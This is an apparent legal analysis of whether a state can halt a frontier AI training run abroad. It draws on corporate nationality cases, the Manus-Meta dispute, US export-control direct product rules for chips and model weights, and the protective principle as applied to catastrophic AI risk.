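Barcelona Traction, Light and Power was a holding company registered in Toronto whose subsidiaries supplied electricity in Catalonia. After a Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, Belgium sued Spain at the International Court of Justice on behalf of Belgian shareholders, who Belgium said owned about 88 per cent of the company. In 1970 the Court rejected the claim by fifteen votes to one. It held that a company's own state should normally bring any claim for a wrong to the company. It identified that state by where the company was incorporated and where it had its registered office, which in this case were both in Canada.

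*Barcelona Traction* concerned diplomatic protection, which is a state's right to bring an international claim for an injury to its national. The International Court of Justice did not decide which states may regulate a company. It reasoned in part that confusion would follow if every shareholder's state could sue, but custom tolerates overlapping claims to prescribe rules. A regulating state could therefore accept the whole judgment and still argue that ownership by its nationals is a genuine connection. Other governments have read the judgment more broadly. In 1982 the European Communities cited it in protesting American pipeline sanctions that covered European subsidiaries of American companies, and a Dutch court refused to apply those sanctions in the *Sensor* case.

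The Court also left open what happens if a registration is only a formality, because Barcelona Traction had kept its registered office, accounts and share register in Canada for decades. The UN International Law Commission proposed in its 2006 draft articles on diplomatic protection that a company's nationality should shift to another state only if that state's nationals control it, its management and financial control are both there, and it has no substantial business in the state of incorporation. The data centre that the regulating state objects to is the best evidence that the developer's move was real. It is also a substantial business, so under this rule the developer would count as a national of the host state even if its board had never moved.

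A developer that changes nationality also gives up some protection. If the host state later seized the data centre, the regulating state could not ordinarily bring a claim on the company's behalf unless a treaty allowed it. The Court did not consider this unfair, since people who register a company abroad usually do so for some advantage.

### Orders that pass through the parent

The parent company is still in the regulating state, which can regulate it directly. Whether that state can also regulate the developer through the parent is more controversial. Section 414 of the *Restatement (Third)* provided that a state may not ordinarily regulate a foreign company merely because the state's nationals own or control it. However, it allowed a state to direct a parent on matters such as group accounts and disclosure to investors. In exceptional cases, it also allowed a state to regulate what the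 subsidiary does, depending on whether the rule is essential to a major national programme, whether the programme can work without covering subsidiaries, and whether the rule conflicts with the law or policy of the subsidiary's state. It required a stronger justification for an order to the subsidiary than for an order to the parent.

A halt statute does fairly well on the first two factors, because a ban on large training runs would achieve little if companies could train through foreign subsidiaries. It does badly on the third, because the host state has chosen to allow the run.

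The United States has used this technique in its sanctions on Iran, which since 2012 have covered foreign companies that Americans own or control. A 50 per cent stake is enough, and the civil penalty for a breach falls on the American parent. A halt statute on the same model would make the parent in the running example liable for the training run. The penalty would have to be large, because the parent's share of the profit would be $3.6 billion on the earlier figures for cost and revenue. The parent could also sell its stake, and the run would then continue under an owner whom the regulating state cannot penalise.

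The Fruehauf case shows that a foreign court can defeat a government's order to a parent company by taking away the parent's control of its subsidiary. Fruehauf-France made truck trailers, and the American Fruehauf Corporation owned about two-thirds of it. In December 1964 the French company agreed to supply 60 trailers to Berliet, a French truck maker, for export to China. The US Treasury, enforcing an embargo on trade with China, ordered the parent to have the contract suspended. Berliet refused to release Fruehauf-France and could have claimed heavy damages, so the French directors, a minority on the board, went to court. A commercial court appointed an administrator to run the company for three months and carry out the contract. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment in May 1965, reasoning that breaking the contract would ruin the company's finances and reputation and put more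 than 600 people out of work. The Treasury dropped its order because the parent no longer controlled the subsidiary.

The French courts relied on the company's interests under French law and did not have to decide whether the American order broke international law, so the case is limited authority on jurisdiction but a useful practical warning. On the earlier figures, the developer loses $30 million for each idle day, so its minority owners could also argue financial ruin. A three-month administration would cover 90 days of a 100-day training run.

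### Manus moves to Singapore

A recent case tested how far a company can leave a state by moving its registration, managers and staff. Manus is an AI agent that can carry out tasks such as building websites with little supervision. Its founder, Xiao Hong, set up Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology in April 2022. Chambers, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that engineers there developed the early version. A Singapore company followed in about 2023. Manus launched in March 2025 and soon raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm.

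The US government opened an inquiry into the investment under its rules on investment in Chinese technology, according to a state television account in 中評社's *中方禁止Manus併購案 釋放了什麼信號？*. Within months the company moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore, dismissed many of its staff in China and stopped offering its service there. By December 2025 it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. On 29 December it announced that it was joining Meta. Press reports put the price at $2 billion to $2.5 billion, though neither company published one.

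China's commerce ministry announced on 8 January 2026 that it would assess whether the deal complied with Chinese rules, including those on technology exports and outbound investment. In March, officials summoned Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. After a meeting, officials told the two men that they could not leave China during the review but could travel within it, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in UDN's *大陸發改委禁止外資收購Manus 要求撤銷交易*. The *Wall Street Journal* described this as guidance rather than a formal exit ban, and the commerce ministry said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter. Quartz (2026) reported that former Manus employees meanwhile kept working at Meta's Singapore office.

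On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, published a decision prohibiting Meta's acquisition of Singapore-based Manus and requiring the parties to cancel it. Meta replied that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law" (Lim, 2026, *Beijing blocks US$2 billion sale of Singapore-based Manus to Meta*). The deal had already closed, and Meta had built some of Manus's technology into its products. A person familiar with the Commission's thinking told the *Financial Times* that the order was mostly a warning because a finished deal is hard to undo (The Decoder, *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*).

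Meta and Manus undid the acquisition anyway. From early June Meta barred Manus and its staff from its internal data systems, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Caixin's *新加坡谈Manus* (2026). On 11 August Manus announced that it would soon be independent again and had to delete some data users had generated since the acquisition (CNA, *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*). It formally resumed independent operations under its founders on 1 September. By the end of that month it was hiring a team to build products for the Chinese market, which it had left a year earlier (Global Times, *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*). In October its parent's new investors included Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, and Tencent also took part in the fundraising (Reuters, *Manus raises more than US$500 million after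 Meta exit*).

### The legal basis in the Chinese notice

The office gave no reasons in its notice and did not cite a statute or name Meta. The operative sentence, which etnet's *國家發改委：依法依規對外資收購Manus項目作出禁止投資決定* reproduces in Chinese, says only that the office acted "in accordance with laws and regulations".

The decision was very likely based on MOFCOM's *外商投资安全审查办法* (2020), because it was issued by the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks, which those measures govern. They let the office prohibit an investment and, if the parties have already gone ahead, require them to restore the earlier position. Press accounts that also mention export controls or data rules draw on the commerce ministry's list from January, but the authorities have not announced any finding under those rules.

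The measures cover direct or indirect investment "within the territory" of China, and the notice did not explain how an American company's purchase of a Singapore company fits that description. The next day, state television quoted an unnamed lawyer and treated the transfer of staff and technology out of China and the later sale to Meta as connected steps, as reported in etnet's *發改委禁外資收購Manus，央視：禁的是企業「洗澡式出海」不合規做法*. Chambers makes a similar argument from the notice's wording, which it translates as the foreign acquisition of "the Manus project". On this reading, the office was reviewing a continuous technology project and not just shares in a Singapore company. The wording is weak support for this reading, because the Chinese phrase can also mean the project of acquiring Manus, and Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) translates it roughly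 that way.

By April 2026 Manus was hard to describe as a Chinese company under any of the three tests, since the company and its headquarters were in Singapore and Meta owned it. China apparently claimed that the deal involved an investment in China, which is a territorial claim about where the business came from. The case is therefore better evidence of how a state can avoid relying on corporate nationality than of a new test for it.

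### What remained within China's reach

China could not have seized anything in Singapore without that state's consent, and it did not need to. The founders went to Beijing when officials called them. Their families, former colleagues and any remaining Chinese companies may also have mattered, although no official has explained why the parties complied. Meta had its own reason to avoid a dispute, since it earned about $18 billion from customers in China in 2024, mostly from companies advertising to people abroad. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), by a lawyer at a Beijing firm, advises companies that moving the headquarters and cutting Chinese staff may not avoid review if the technology, people or data keep close ties to China. The outcome supports that advice, but one unexplained decision does not show how close the ties must be.

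Singapore did not object to China's intervention. At a forum on 6 July, the minister Chee Hong Tat said that it had not broken local law and that Singapore respected the security concerns of both China and the United States. China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026) reports his view that a company's home government decides whether it may leave for Singapore. The lack of a protest helps China's claim a little. But the minister did not endorse China's legal theory, and Singapore, a small state that trades heavily with both powers, had political reasons to avoid a quarrel.

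Singapore also had less at stake than the host state in the running example would have. China cancelled a sale, and Manus went on operating from Singapore, whereas a halt order would shut down an activity that the host state's law allows on its territory.

The developer's place of registration matters less than what remains in the regulating state. The parent, its bank accounts and the 20 employees who work from that state did not move when the developer reincorporated, and the state can act against all of them. If none of these remained, a statute that still treated the developer as a national would be hard to enforce, and the state would depend on people coming back, as the Manus founders did. The state would also have to act much faster than China did. China's order came 119 days after Manus announced the sale, and independent operation resumed 127 days after that. A 100-day training run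 begun at the announcement would have finished before the order.

A state could intervene earlier by requiring a licence before a frontier developer transfers its staff, code or weights to a foreign company. At that point the developer is still the state's national under every test of corporate nationality, and most of what the state wants to control is still on its territory.

### Companies that operate the data centre

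The nationality of the data centre operator may matter more than the developer's. Developers often rent computers from an operator, which can switch off a training run even if the developer refuses to stop. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 775 data centre projects outside the United States, some of them only planned, using public information up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent by investment value, and 56 per cent by value among projects with reported AI uses. Chinese companies operated 5 per cent by value, which is probably too low because public data on China is poor. Operators from the host country accounted for 11 per cent.

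An earlier estimate put 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity inside the United States. If American companies also operate 48 per cent of the capacity elsewhere, the United States might have some basis for jurisdiction over 76 per cent of the total. Richardson and colleagues call this a rough initial estimate. It uses money invested as a measure of computing power, and they could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the investment value in their sample.

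The review's legal assumption, which assigns operators to countries by headquarters, deserves as much caution as its numbers. A cloud company often runs its foreign data centres through local subsidiaries, which are nationals of the host state under the incorporation test. The United States could order the parent to cut off a customer, and a parent that manages its data centres centrally might be able to do so remotely. A court in the host state could then appoint someone to keep the subsidiary running, as the French courts did in 1965. Keeping it running would be much easier if local staff could operate the machines without the parent's software and passwords.

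## Claims that follow chips, software and model weights

If engineers in the regulating state designed the chips in the developer's data centre, that state might argue that its authority follows the chips wherever they go, even if the developer and the operator are both foreign companies. The United States makes claims of this kind under its Export Administration Regulations. Like any state, it controls goods that leave its territory, but it also requires licences when foreign owners send some of those goods on to another country, which is called re-export. It also claims authority over some goods that have never been in the United States, because they were made with American technology, software or equipment.

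The last of these claims is the foreign direct product rule, which *Out of Control* (Teter, 2026) dates to 1959. According to *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law* (Voetelink, 2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security first aimed the rule at a single company in 2020, when it restricted foreign-made goods for the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. The rule also covered less sensitive goods for the first time. Versions for Russia, Belarus, Chinese supercomputing and Iran followed by February 2023. The rule can apply to products with no American parts, since a separate rule covers foreign goods that contain them.

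### One chip, from design to data centre

The Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation, *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, can bring a foreign-made item under American rules if the item is the "direct product" of specified technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that is itself such a direct product or has a major component that is. Each version of the rule adds its own conditions about the type of product and where it is going or who will use it, which the Bureau's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) sets out in a table.

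Suppose a British company's engineers in Cambridge design an AI chip as powerful as Nvidia's H100, using software from two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence. If the software is on the specified list, the chip is a direct product of that software, even though no American has worked on the chip.

A factory in Taiwan then makes the chip with American etching and testing machines. These machines are direct products of American technology, so the chip would qualify by the second route even if the British company had written all its own design software.

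Next the company sells the chip to a data centre in the United Arab Emirates. The version for advanced computing generally covers chips above 4,800 units of total processing performance, and this one has about 15,800. Under the Bureau's October 2023 revision, a sale to the Emirates needed a US licence, so the British company would have to apply to the US government to ship its own design from Taiwan. A sale to Germany normally did not need one, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

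The chip remains under American rules after the operator installs it. Selling it to another company in the same city may require another licence, and under the remote access rule of November 2026, a change in the data centre's customers can also require one.

Foreign buyers often cannot tell how a chip was made, so the regulations include a model certificate in which a supplier's official attests that the goods fall under the rule. The certificate was still in CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, last checked in August 2026. Companies thus pass the rule on to one another through ordinary paperwork. Breaking it can be expensive. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for supplying Huawei with more than 7 million foreign-made drives. However, Seagate has large operations in the United States, so the case is weak evidence of what the Bureau could do to a company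 with none.

### The Siberian pipeline and the Dutch geophones

The best-known legal test of these claims involved a gas pipeline that the Soviet Union was building to Western Europe. In December 1981, after the Polish government declared martial law, President Reagan restricted exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. *In the Wake of the Pipeline Embargo* (Cogswell, 1984) gives the example of a European gas turbine that contained rotors and blades made by General Electric. The European manufacturer could no longer export it for the pipeline.

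In June 1982 Reagan extended the controls to goods with no American parts. The new rules covered all exports by foreign subsidiaries of American companies, as well as foreign products derived from American technical data. The rule on technical data applied if the recipient had given a written assurance, had agreed by contract to follow American export rules, or was paying royalties to an American. It also applied to contracts already under way, so a company that obeyed could owe damages to its Soviet customer. The head of the US Chamber of Commerce criticised the measures as unilateral, extraterritorial and retroactive, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

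Britain and France told their companies to deliver anyway. In August the European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982) argued that the United States had no jurisdiction and that "Goods and technology do not have any nationality". The comments cited decisions from Hong Kong and Antwerp under which American authority over American goods ended once a ship unloaded them in another country. They rejected the protective principle because the United States had relied on its foreign policy powers, not its national security powers. They also found no direct and substantial effect on American territory.

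A Dutch court reached much the same result a month later. In *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982), a French company had ordered 2,400 strings of geophones, instruments that detect vibrations in the ground, for delivery to the Soviet Union. The seller, Sensor, was a Dutch company with an American parent, and it refused to deliver because of the embargo. The president of the District Court in The Hague found that Dutch law governed the contract. He accepted that a Dutch court could sometimes take account of another country's mandatory rules, but only if international law allowed that country to make them. He therefore went through the possible bases:

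- **Nationality.** Sensor was Dutch because it had been formed under Dutch law and had its registered office and management in the Netherlands. A 1956 treaty with the United States used the place of formation as well. The answer might have been different if the American rule had aimed only to stop Americans from evading the embargo by setting up companies abroad.
- **The protective principle.** The foreign policy aim of the embargo was not among the interests it protects, such as a state's security or creditworthiness.
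- **Effects.** The judge could not see how a foreign company's export of non-American goods to the Soviet Union would have direct and unlawful effects in the United States.

He ordered Sensor to deliver. The ruling is careful but has limited weight, since it came from one judge in urgent proceedings. It also did not decide whether the United States could control American-made goods after export, because the geophones were not American. The remark about evasion could help the regulating state in the running example, because the developer left after the halt statute passed. However, *Sensor* concerned a rule about ownership, not chips.

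Reagan lifted the controls in November 1982, before any American court had settled the question. The State Department continued to defend the claim to jurisdiction over foreign subsidiaries and licensees, and treated the dispute as a matter for diplomacy.

### Model weights trained on American chips

In January 2025 the Bureau extended the same reasoning from chips to the models trained on them. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* controlled the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers have not published the weights. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), the threshold was 10^26 operations of training computation, and the Bureau would presume against granting a licence. On the earlier figures, 100,000 H100 chips would pass that threshold in about 29 days.

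A new direct product rule extended the control to weights that foreign developers produced abroad with advanced chips. The rationale was that American law applies to the weights because they were made using chips that were themselves made using American software. The framework largely exempted companies headquartered in 18 allied countries. It did not cover published weights, even for very large models, so a developer could avoid the control by publishing its weights.

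The control applied when someone exported the weights, sent them on to another country or transferred them to someone else in the same country, so it would not have stopped a training run. A developer like the one in the running example could have finished the run and used the model on its own machines, though a licence refusal could have kept it from moving the weights to data centres in other countries. The framework put some pressure on training through cloud companies. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) notes a new compliance warning for them about training advanced models.

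Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework, told its enforcement staff not to apply it and promised a replacement. The Bureau's guidance on AI training, issued the same day, covers services, and its remote access rule of November 2026 covers chips. Neither requires a separate licence for weights. The episode shows that officials thought they could claim jurisdiction over foreign-trained weights, but they never enforced the claim, so no court or foreign government had to respond to it.

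### Security, consent and silence

Dodge (2023) finds in *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)* that none of the six recognised bases covers the foreign direct product rules. That list is not exhaustive, but he doubts that the origin of technology could by itself be a genuine connection.

Voetelink argues that the protective principle can justify the rules, but urges the United States to substantiate its security reasons better. The European reply of 1982 would not work against the chip rules, because the Bureau now expressly relies on national security. But relying on the protective principle makes the origin of the goods legally unimportant. If selling an advanced chip to a hostile army threatens American security enough to give the United States jurisdiction, it does so whether or not the designers used American software. The security threat would then have to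 justify the whole claim, and origin would only limit how far the United States chooses to go.

Another defence is that the buyer consented. Governments often sell weapons on condition that the buyer asks before passing them on, which is why several countries needed German approval to send their Leopard tanks to Ukraine in 2023. Few people object to this, because the buying government accepted the condition. A company can also accept conditions on the chips it buys, and it then cannot complain that it had no way of knowing the rules. But the European Communities argued that a private contract cannot create regulatory jurisdiction, and that a company cannot give up its own state's right to object. That seems right, because a buyer who breaks its promise can owe damages to the seller, but the promise does not bind the next owner of the chips or the host state.

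A regulating state has a stronger claim to jurisdiction when it refuses to supply goods. Dodge regards limits on exports from the United States, including exports to blacklisted companies, as ordinary territorial jurisdiction. By that reasoning, the United States could stop selling machines to any factory that made chips for a forbidden customer. The factory might then behave exactly as the direct product rule requires. Legally, however, the government would be withholding US goods, whereas the rule lets it punish a foreign company for a sale between two foreign countries.

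Acceptance by other states could in time create a new basis of jurisdiction. China has protested against the chip rules, but Dodge points out that Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands have not, although their companies are the most affected. Voetelink also found little international criticism of the recent rules. In 1982, by contrast, America's allies called similar rules unlawful. In October 2025 China announced a comparable claim over some foreign-made goods, which makes its objection in principle harder to sustain.

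This is evidence of a customary rule, but it probably does not establish one yet. A state's silence is the strongest evidence when the state has a reason to object, and the United States has often removed that reason by exempting friendly countries. The Russian version exempted countries that adopted similar controls, and the December 2024 version for chipmaking equipment exempted Japan and the Netherlands, among others. Their governments may have been content with the policy, or with their exemption, without accepting the legal theory. When the January 2025 framework limited chip sales to some EU members, two European commissioners complained publicly about access to chips, not about jurisdiction.

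Courts also get few chances to decide whether the rule is lawful. Teter thinks the rule's expansion is increasingly in tension with international law, but that companies are unlikely to seek relief and win. American law excludes most export control decisions from ordinary judicial review, and a company that depends on American machines has little to gain from suing the government that licenses them. The lack of judgments against the rule is therefore weak evidence that it is lawful.

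Even if states' acceptance made these rules lawful, it would cover only the controls they have accepted, which are those on sales of advanced chips to military rivals. A ban on training in a friendly country would be a new claim, and the host state would have good reason to protest.

### The chips in the running example

The regulating state has a clear connection to the design of the chips but a much weaker one to the training run, because the designers finished their work long before it and did not choose how the developer would use the chips. Requiring a licence to resell the chips would be fairly close to existing practice. Making it an offence for a foreign company to train above the limit on those chips in its own country would go well beyond existing practice.

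The timing of a computation limit affects both its legal basis and its practical effect. If the state attached the limit to the chips before the sale, the developer bought them knowing the condition. If the state adopted it later, it would face the complaint that Europeans made in 1982 about contracts already under way. Once the chips are in the data centre, the state can only withhold replacements, newer chips and software updates. Suppose the developer has 100,000 chips and 1 in 100 fails each month. It would lose about 3,300 over a 100-day training run, so a small stock of spares would be enough to finish. Withholding supplies would do more damage to the developer's next model.

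The developer could also buy chips designed elsewhere. That would end the claim based on design, but a regulating state with a large chip equipment industry could still claim jurisdiction if the factory used its equipment. The United States does this with Chinese chips. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world broke American rules, on the theory that their makers had probably used American technology without a licence. It soon reworded this as a warning about the risk of breaking the rules. *United States Announces Export Controls* observes that all high-end chips have some connection to the United States. Few other states could make that claim, so a rule based on origin would give power over AI projects everywhere to only a handful of countries.

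That power also depends on buyers having no other supplier. After the pipeline dispute, a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that foreign customers had come to doubt American suppliers in general, including those whose products the controls had never covered. If the host state and its partners learned to design and make frontier chips without the regulating state's software or machines, the regulating state would have no claim based on origin, however much computation the developer used.

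## The protective principle and catastrophic risk

Jurisdiction under a halt statute based on national security would rest on the protective principle, so it would not depend on who designed the chips, who owns the developer or whether the developer ever sells the model.

### The text and the accepted offences

Section 412 of the *Restatement (Fourth)*, reprinted in the H2O online casebook page *Protective Principle*, covers foreigners' conduct abroad that is "directed against the security of the state" or against a few of its other basic interests. Its examples include spying, some terrorism, killing government officials, counterfeiting currency, forging official documents, lying under oath to a consul, and plotting to break immigration or customs laws. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), a state may also use the protective principle against its own nationals,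 but it rarely needs to because nationality already gives it jurisdiction.

Article 7 of the 1935 Harvard draft convention gives a state jurisdiction over foreigners' crimes abroad against its "security, territorial integrity or political independence", and Article 8 adds counterfeiting and the forgery of public documents. Article 7 makes an exception, which Section 412 does not, if the foreigner acted "in exercise of a liberty guaranteed the alien by the law of the place".

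Offences covered by the protective principle usually matter a great deal to one state and very little to the state where they happen. In 1882 a Texas court upheld a law against forging Texas land titles outside Texas, reasoning that Louisiana might not treat the forgery as a crime and would have no interest in punishing it. *Jurisdiction with Respect to Crime* gives the same justification for countries' use of protective jurisdiction. It found that practically every country except Britain and the United States claimed this jurisdiction, and that few could rely on their neighbours to punish plots against them.

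The state does not have to show that the conduct affected its territory or even, as Resar explains, that it could have. A gang that forges a country's passports abroad commits the offence even if the police seize every passport before anyone travels.

### How the principle has grown

Governments have long applied the principle to much more than spying and forgery. In 1890 a German court convicted a Frenchman of sedition for shouting "Vive la France" in France, partly because people in Germany could hear him. After the First World War, French courts upheld a twenty-year sentence against Captain Urios, a Spanish merchant seaman, for corresponding from Spain with subjects of an enemy power. The Harvard drafters considered the French cases inadmissible. Thailand has used its law against insulting the monarchy in a similar way. In 2011 a court there imprisoned Joe Gordon, a Thai-born American,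 over a translation of a banned royal biography he had posted online while living in Colorado. China defends the reach of Hong Kong's security law on the same basis.

American courts expanded the principle through drug cases. In *United States v Romero-Galue* (1985), which concerned marijuana on a Panamanian boat in the Caribbean, a federal appeals court reasoned that the United States could prosecute foreigners for possessing drugs on foreign ships on the high seas even without an agreement with the flag state. In *United States v Martinez-Hidalgo* (1993), another appeals court did not require proof that the drugs were bound for the United States. The appeals court for the western states has disagreed and required a connection to the United States. In *United States v Campbell* (2011), a trial court applied the principle to an Australian who sought a bribe on a US-funded project in Afghanistan.

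Critics call the principle "self-judging" because many states and scholars hold that each state decides for itself which interests are essential, and so can reject other governments' objections to its choice. Resar finds that because the principle also has no effects requirement, almost nothing limits it. Her example is China's list of security fields, which includes "cultural security" and "polar security".

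### The case for covering a dangerous training run

If the regulating state believes that the developer's model could kill millions of its people, it has a serious argument that the protective principle lets it forbid the training run.

Supporters of applying the protective principle to catastrophic risk would begin with the offenses it is already accepted to cover. One is perjury before a consul, and the harm from one false visa application is trivial compared with the loss of 5 million people and perhaps of a working government. They would argue that if protecting the visa system is an essential interest, protecting the survival of the population should be one too.

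The state also does not have to wait for harm. A court can try a passport forger before anyone has used the passport, and the same reasoning seems stronger where the harm would be irreversible, since a catastrophe might leave no court to hold the trial. The host state's law allows the training run, which further strengthens the argument, because the historical reason for protective jurisdiction is that the other state leaves the danger unpunished.

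The usual fairness objections are weak against this developer. Nautilus Institute's *Extraterritorial Jurisdiction over Dual Use Nuclear Commodity Smuggling and International Law* describes the core problem as subjecting someone to a law he could not reasonably have expected to govern him, but this developer knew about the halt statute and apparently left because of it. The statute also would not threaten ordinary travellers as speech laws do, since only a few companies can afford a frontier training run. Most of the precedents are criminal, but Ryngaert, quoted by Resar, reports that most observers would also apply the principle to administrative rules based on national security. The regulating state could therefore issue a prohibition order to the company without prosecuting anyone.

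### Acting against a state without meaning to

Most accounts of the principle use the words "directed against", and the developer would argue that its conduct was not directed against anyone. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* gives this reading some support. Its clause on effects covers conduct that "has or is intended to have" a substantial effect, whereas its clause on protection contains no wording like "has" that would cover unintended effects. On this reading, an accidental danger falls under the effects doctrine.

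The accepted offences do not require hostility toward the state, however. A counterfeiter wants money, and someone who lies to a consul wants a visa. Their conduct is "directed" at the state because it operates on something that belongs to the state, such as its currency or border controls. Training a model does not operate on anything belonging to the regulating state. Engineers could do the same work if that state did not exist, unlike someone forging its passports.

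The regulating state's best answer is that courts have not always insisted on the narrow wording. Drug traffickers aim at customers, not governments. Yet in *Romero-Galue*, a drug trafficking case, the court described the principle as covering conduct that threatens a nation's security or could interfere with its government. A 1926 League of Nations report, which Resar quotes, referred to "acts susceptible of causing injury" to a state's essential interests. A sufficiently dangerous run would fit both descriptions.

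But critics cite the drug cases among their examples of overreach, and most of those cases concerned ships on the high seas, where no host state governs. They are weak support for a claim over a data centre in a foreign city. The claim would be much stronger if the developer knew of a specific danger to the regulating state and went ahead anyway. Such knowledge is not hostility, but it is arguably closer to the state of mind of a counterfeiter, who knows whose currency he is forging.

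### Probability and the judge of it

Because the protective principle requires no effect, it has no rule about how probable an effect must be. A state whose halt statute failed the foreseeability requirement of the effects doctrine could therefore relabel its claim as protection. A court would have good reason to resist this, since allowing it would leave the stricter effects doctrine with no purpose.

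One reply is that counterfeiting law is aimed at the practice, since a single false banknote does no measurable damage to a state's credit but unrestricted forgery would. Suppose ten developers each carry out three frontier runs a year, and each run has the 1 in 500 chance of disaster that the regulating state's advisers estimate. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 6 per cent a year and 45 per cent over ten years. A legislature could reasonably treat that as a threat to national survival, even though each individual run would almost certainly be safe.

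This is probably the strongest form of the probability argument, but it depends on the estimate of 1 in 500. With the developer's estimate of 1 in 5 million, the chance over ten years is about 1 in 17,000. The two estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, and if the principle is truly self-judging, the regulating state decides which one to use.

Trade law suggests a middle course. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let a member restrict trade for security reasons, and Russia relied on this exception to defend its restrictions on Ukrainian goods travelling through its territory. In 2019 a WTO panel found that Russia was not the only judge of whether the exception applied. The panel reviewed whether the measures were plausibly connected with the security interest, and accepted them. The United States rejects this kind of review, and a ruling on a trade treaty does not bind a court considering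 jurisdiction. The approach is still a useful model because it leaves a government considerable freedom while requiring some evidence.

A court reviewing a halt statute this way would ask whether the regulating state stops comparable runs at home. It would also want evidence about the specific model, such as tests on earlier versions, and a reason why isolating the run from outside networks would not be enough. A state that had done no tests of its own and let its companies train similar models should probably lose.

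### The host state's permission

Under the Harvard proviso, a foreigner has a complete defence if, in carrying out the run, they exercised a liberty guaranteed by the host state's constitution, legislation or an authoritative court decision. Mere permission is not enough, as the commentary states that it is no defence that local law does not punish the act. The drafters had free speech, a free press and free assembly in mind.

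In the running example, the host state's law allows the run, but permission alone would not meet the proviso. The host state might turn that permission into a guaranteed liberty by passing a short statute like Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025, which limits the state government's power to restrict private use of computing resources. An American appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code, so publishing code could already qualify in some places, though operating 100,000 chips is much harder to describe as speech.

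Noah Bialostozky, a UN lawyer, objected in a 2014 article that the proviso obliges states to pass laws guaranteeing whatever another state might criminalise. Resar agrees. That burden is small here, because a single host state defending a single industry could legislate quickly. The more serious weakness is that the proviso is not law. Its drafters offered it as a compromise between states that claimed broad jurisdiction and states that claimed very little, and they acknowledged that it did not restate existing practice. The regulating state could also cite a 1931 resolution of the Institute of International Law, a private body of scholars, which accepted protective jurisdiction even over acts that are not punishable where they are committed.

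How the host state came to permit a project ought to matter too. The principle developed to deal with states that neglected to protect others. A host state that licenses training runs, inspects laboratories and requires safeguards has not neglected the danger, only judged it differently. *Extraterritoriality's Empire* argues that a state violates self-determination when it subjects another people to legal norms they have not freely endorsed. This argument is particularly strong if the host state's legislature debated the risk and accepted it. But the people of the regulating state did not endorse the risk either, and they might die of it. Both sides can therefore appeal to self-determination, and neither has an obviously stronger claim.

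Iain Cameron, who published a book on the protective principle in 1994, argued that a state may have a general duty to notify other states before it asserts jurisdiction and to consult them about conflicts of interest. Consultation would be useful here because the host state may hold test results that would change the regulating state's estimate of the risk.

### A danger to every state

The text of section 412 does not require that a threat concern only one state. A model that endangers everyone also endangers the regulating state, whose government still has an interest in survival even though other governments share it.

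The protective principle rests on the idea that the host state has little reason to prevent harm to another state, as Louisiana had no interest in protecting Texas land titles. A worldwide disaster would also kill the host state's own people, so its incentive to prevent one is much stronger than in the standard cases, though it may still be too weak. If 100 states would lose equally, the host state bears one hundredth of the expected loss, while it may receive most of the tax revenue, jobs and military advantage. The justification therefore still applies in part, because the host state is gambling partly with other people's lives.

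States have sometimes treated threats as shared. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union and its allies claimed jurisdiction over offences against one another's security. In 1958 a Bavarian court upheld a conviction for revealing, in another country, secrets about allied forces stationed in West Germany. The rationale was that members of an alliance are so united that a threat to one is a threat to all. These precedents concern allies, and extending them to the whole world would let any government claim jurisdiction on behalf of all the others.

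Resar herself thinks unilateral protection stops being useful when a danger is truly global. Her example is terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, when UN Security Council Resolution 1373 required every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism. Resolution 1540 of 2004 did something similar for the supply of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to non-state groups. A resolution on training runs would solve most of the jurisdictional problem, but all five permanent members would have to agree or at least abstain, and several of them are among the most likely host states.

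### When a rival makes the same claim

A state's rivals can assert any basis of jurisdiction that it asserts. Suppose the regulating state has a defence laboratory that trains models to find weaknesses in foreign computer networks. A rival whose networks are among the targets could pass its own halt statute and charge the laboratory's engineers. The rival's claim would be stronger than the regulating state's claim over the developer, because the laboratory's work is actually directed against the rival.

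The engineers would risk arrest whenever they travelled abroad. In December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, while she was changing planes in Vancouver. The United States wanted to try her for fraud connected with Huawei's business in Iran, and it has defended its Iran sanctions under the protective principle. China soon detained two Canadians, and the dispute lasted almost three years. Warrants for AI researchers could easily lead to similar arrests and detentions by both sides.

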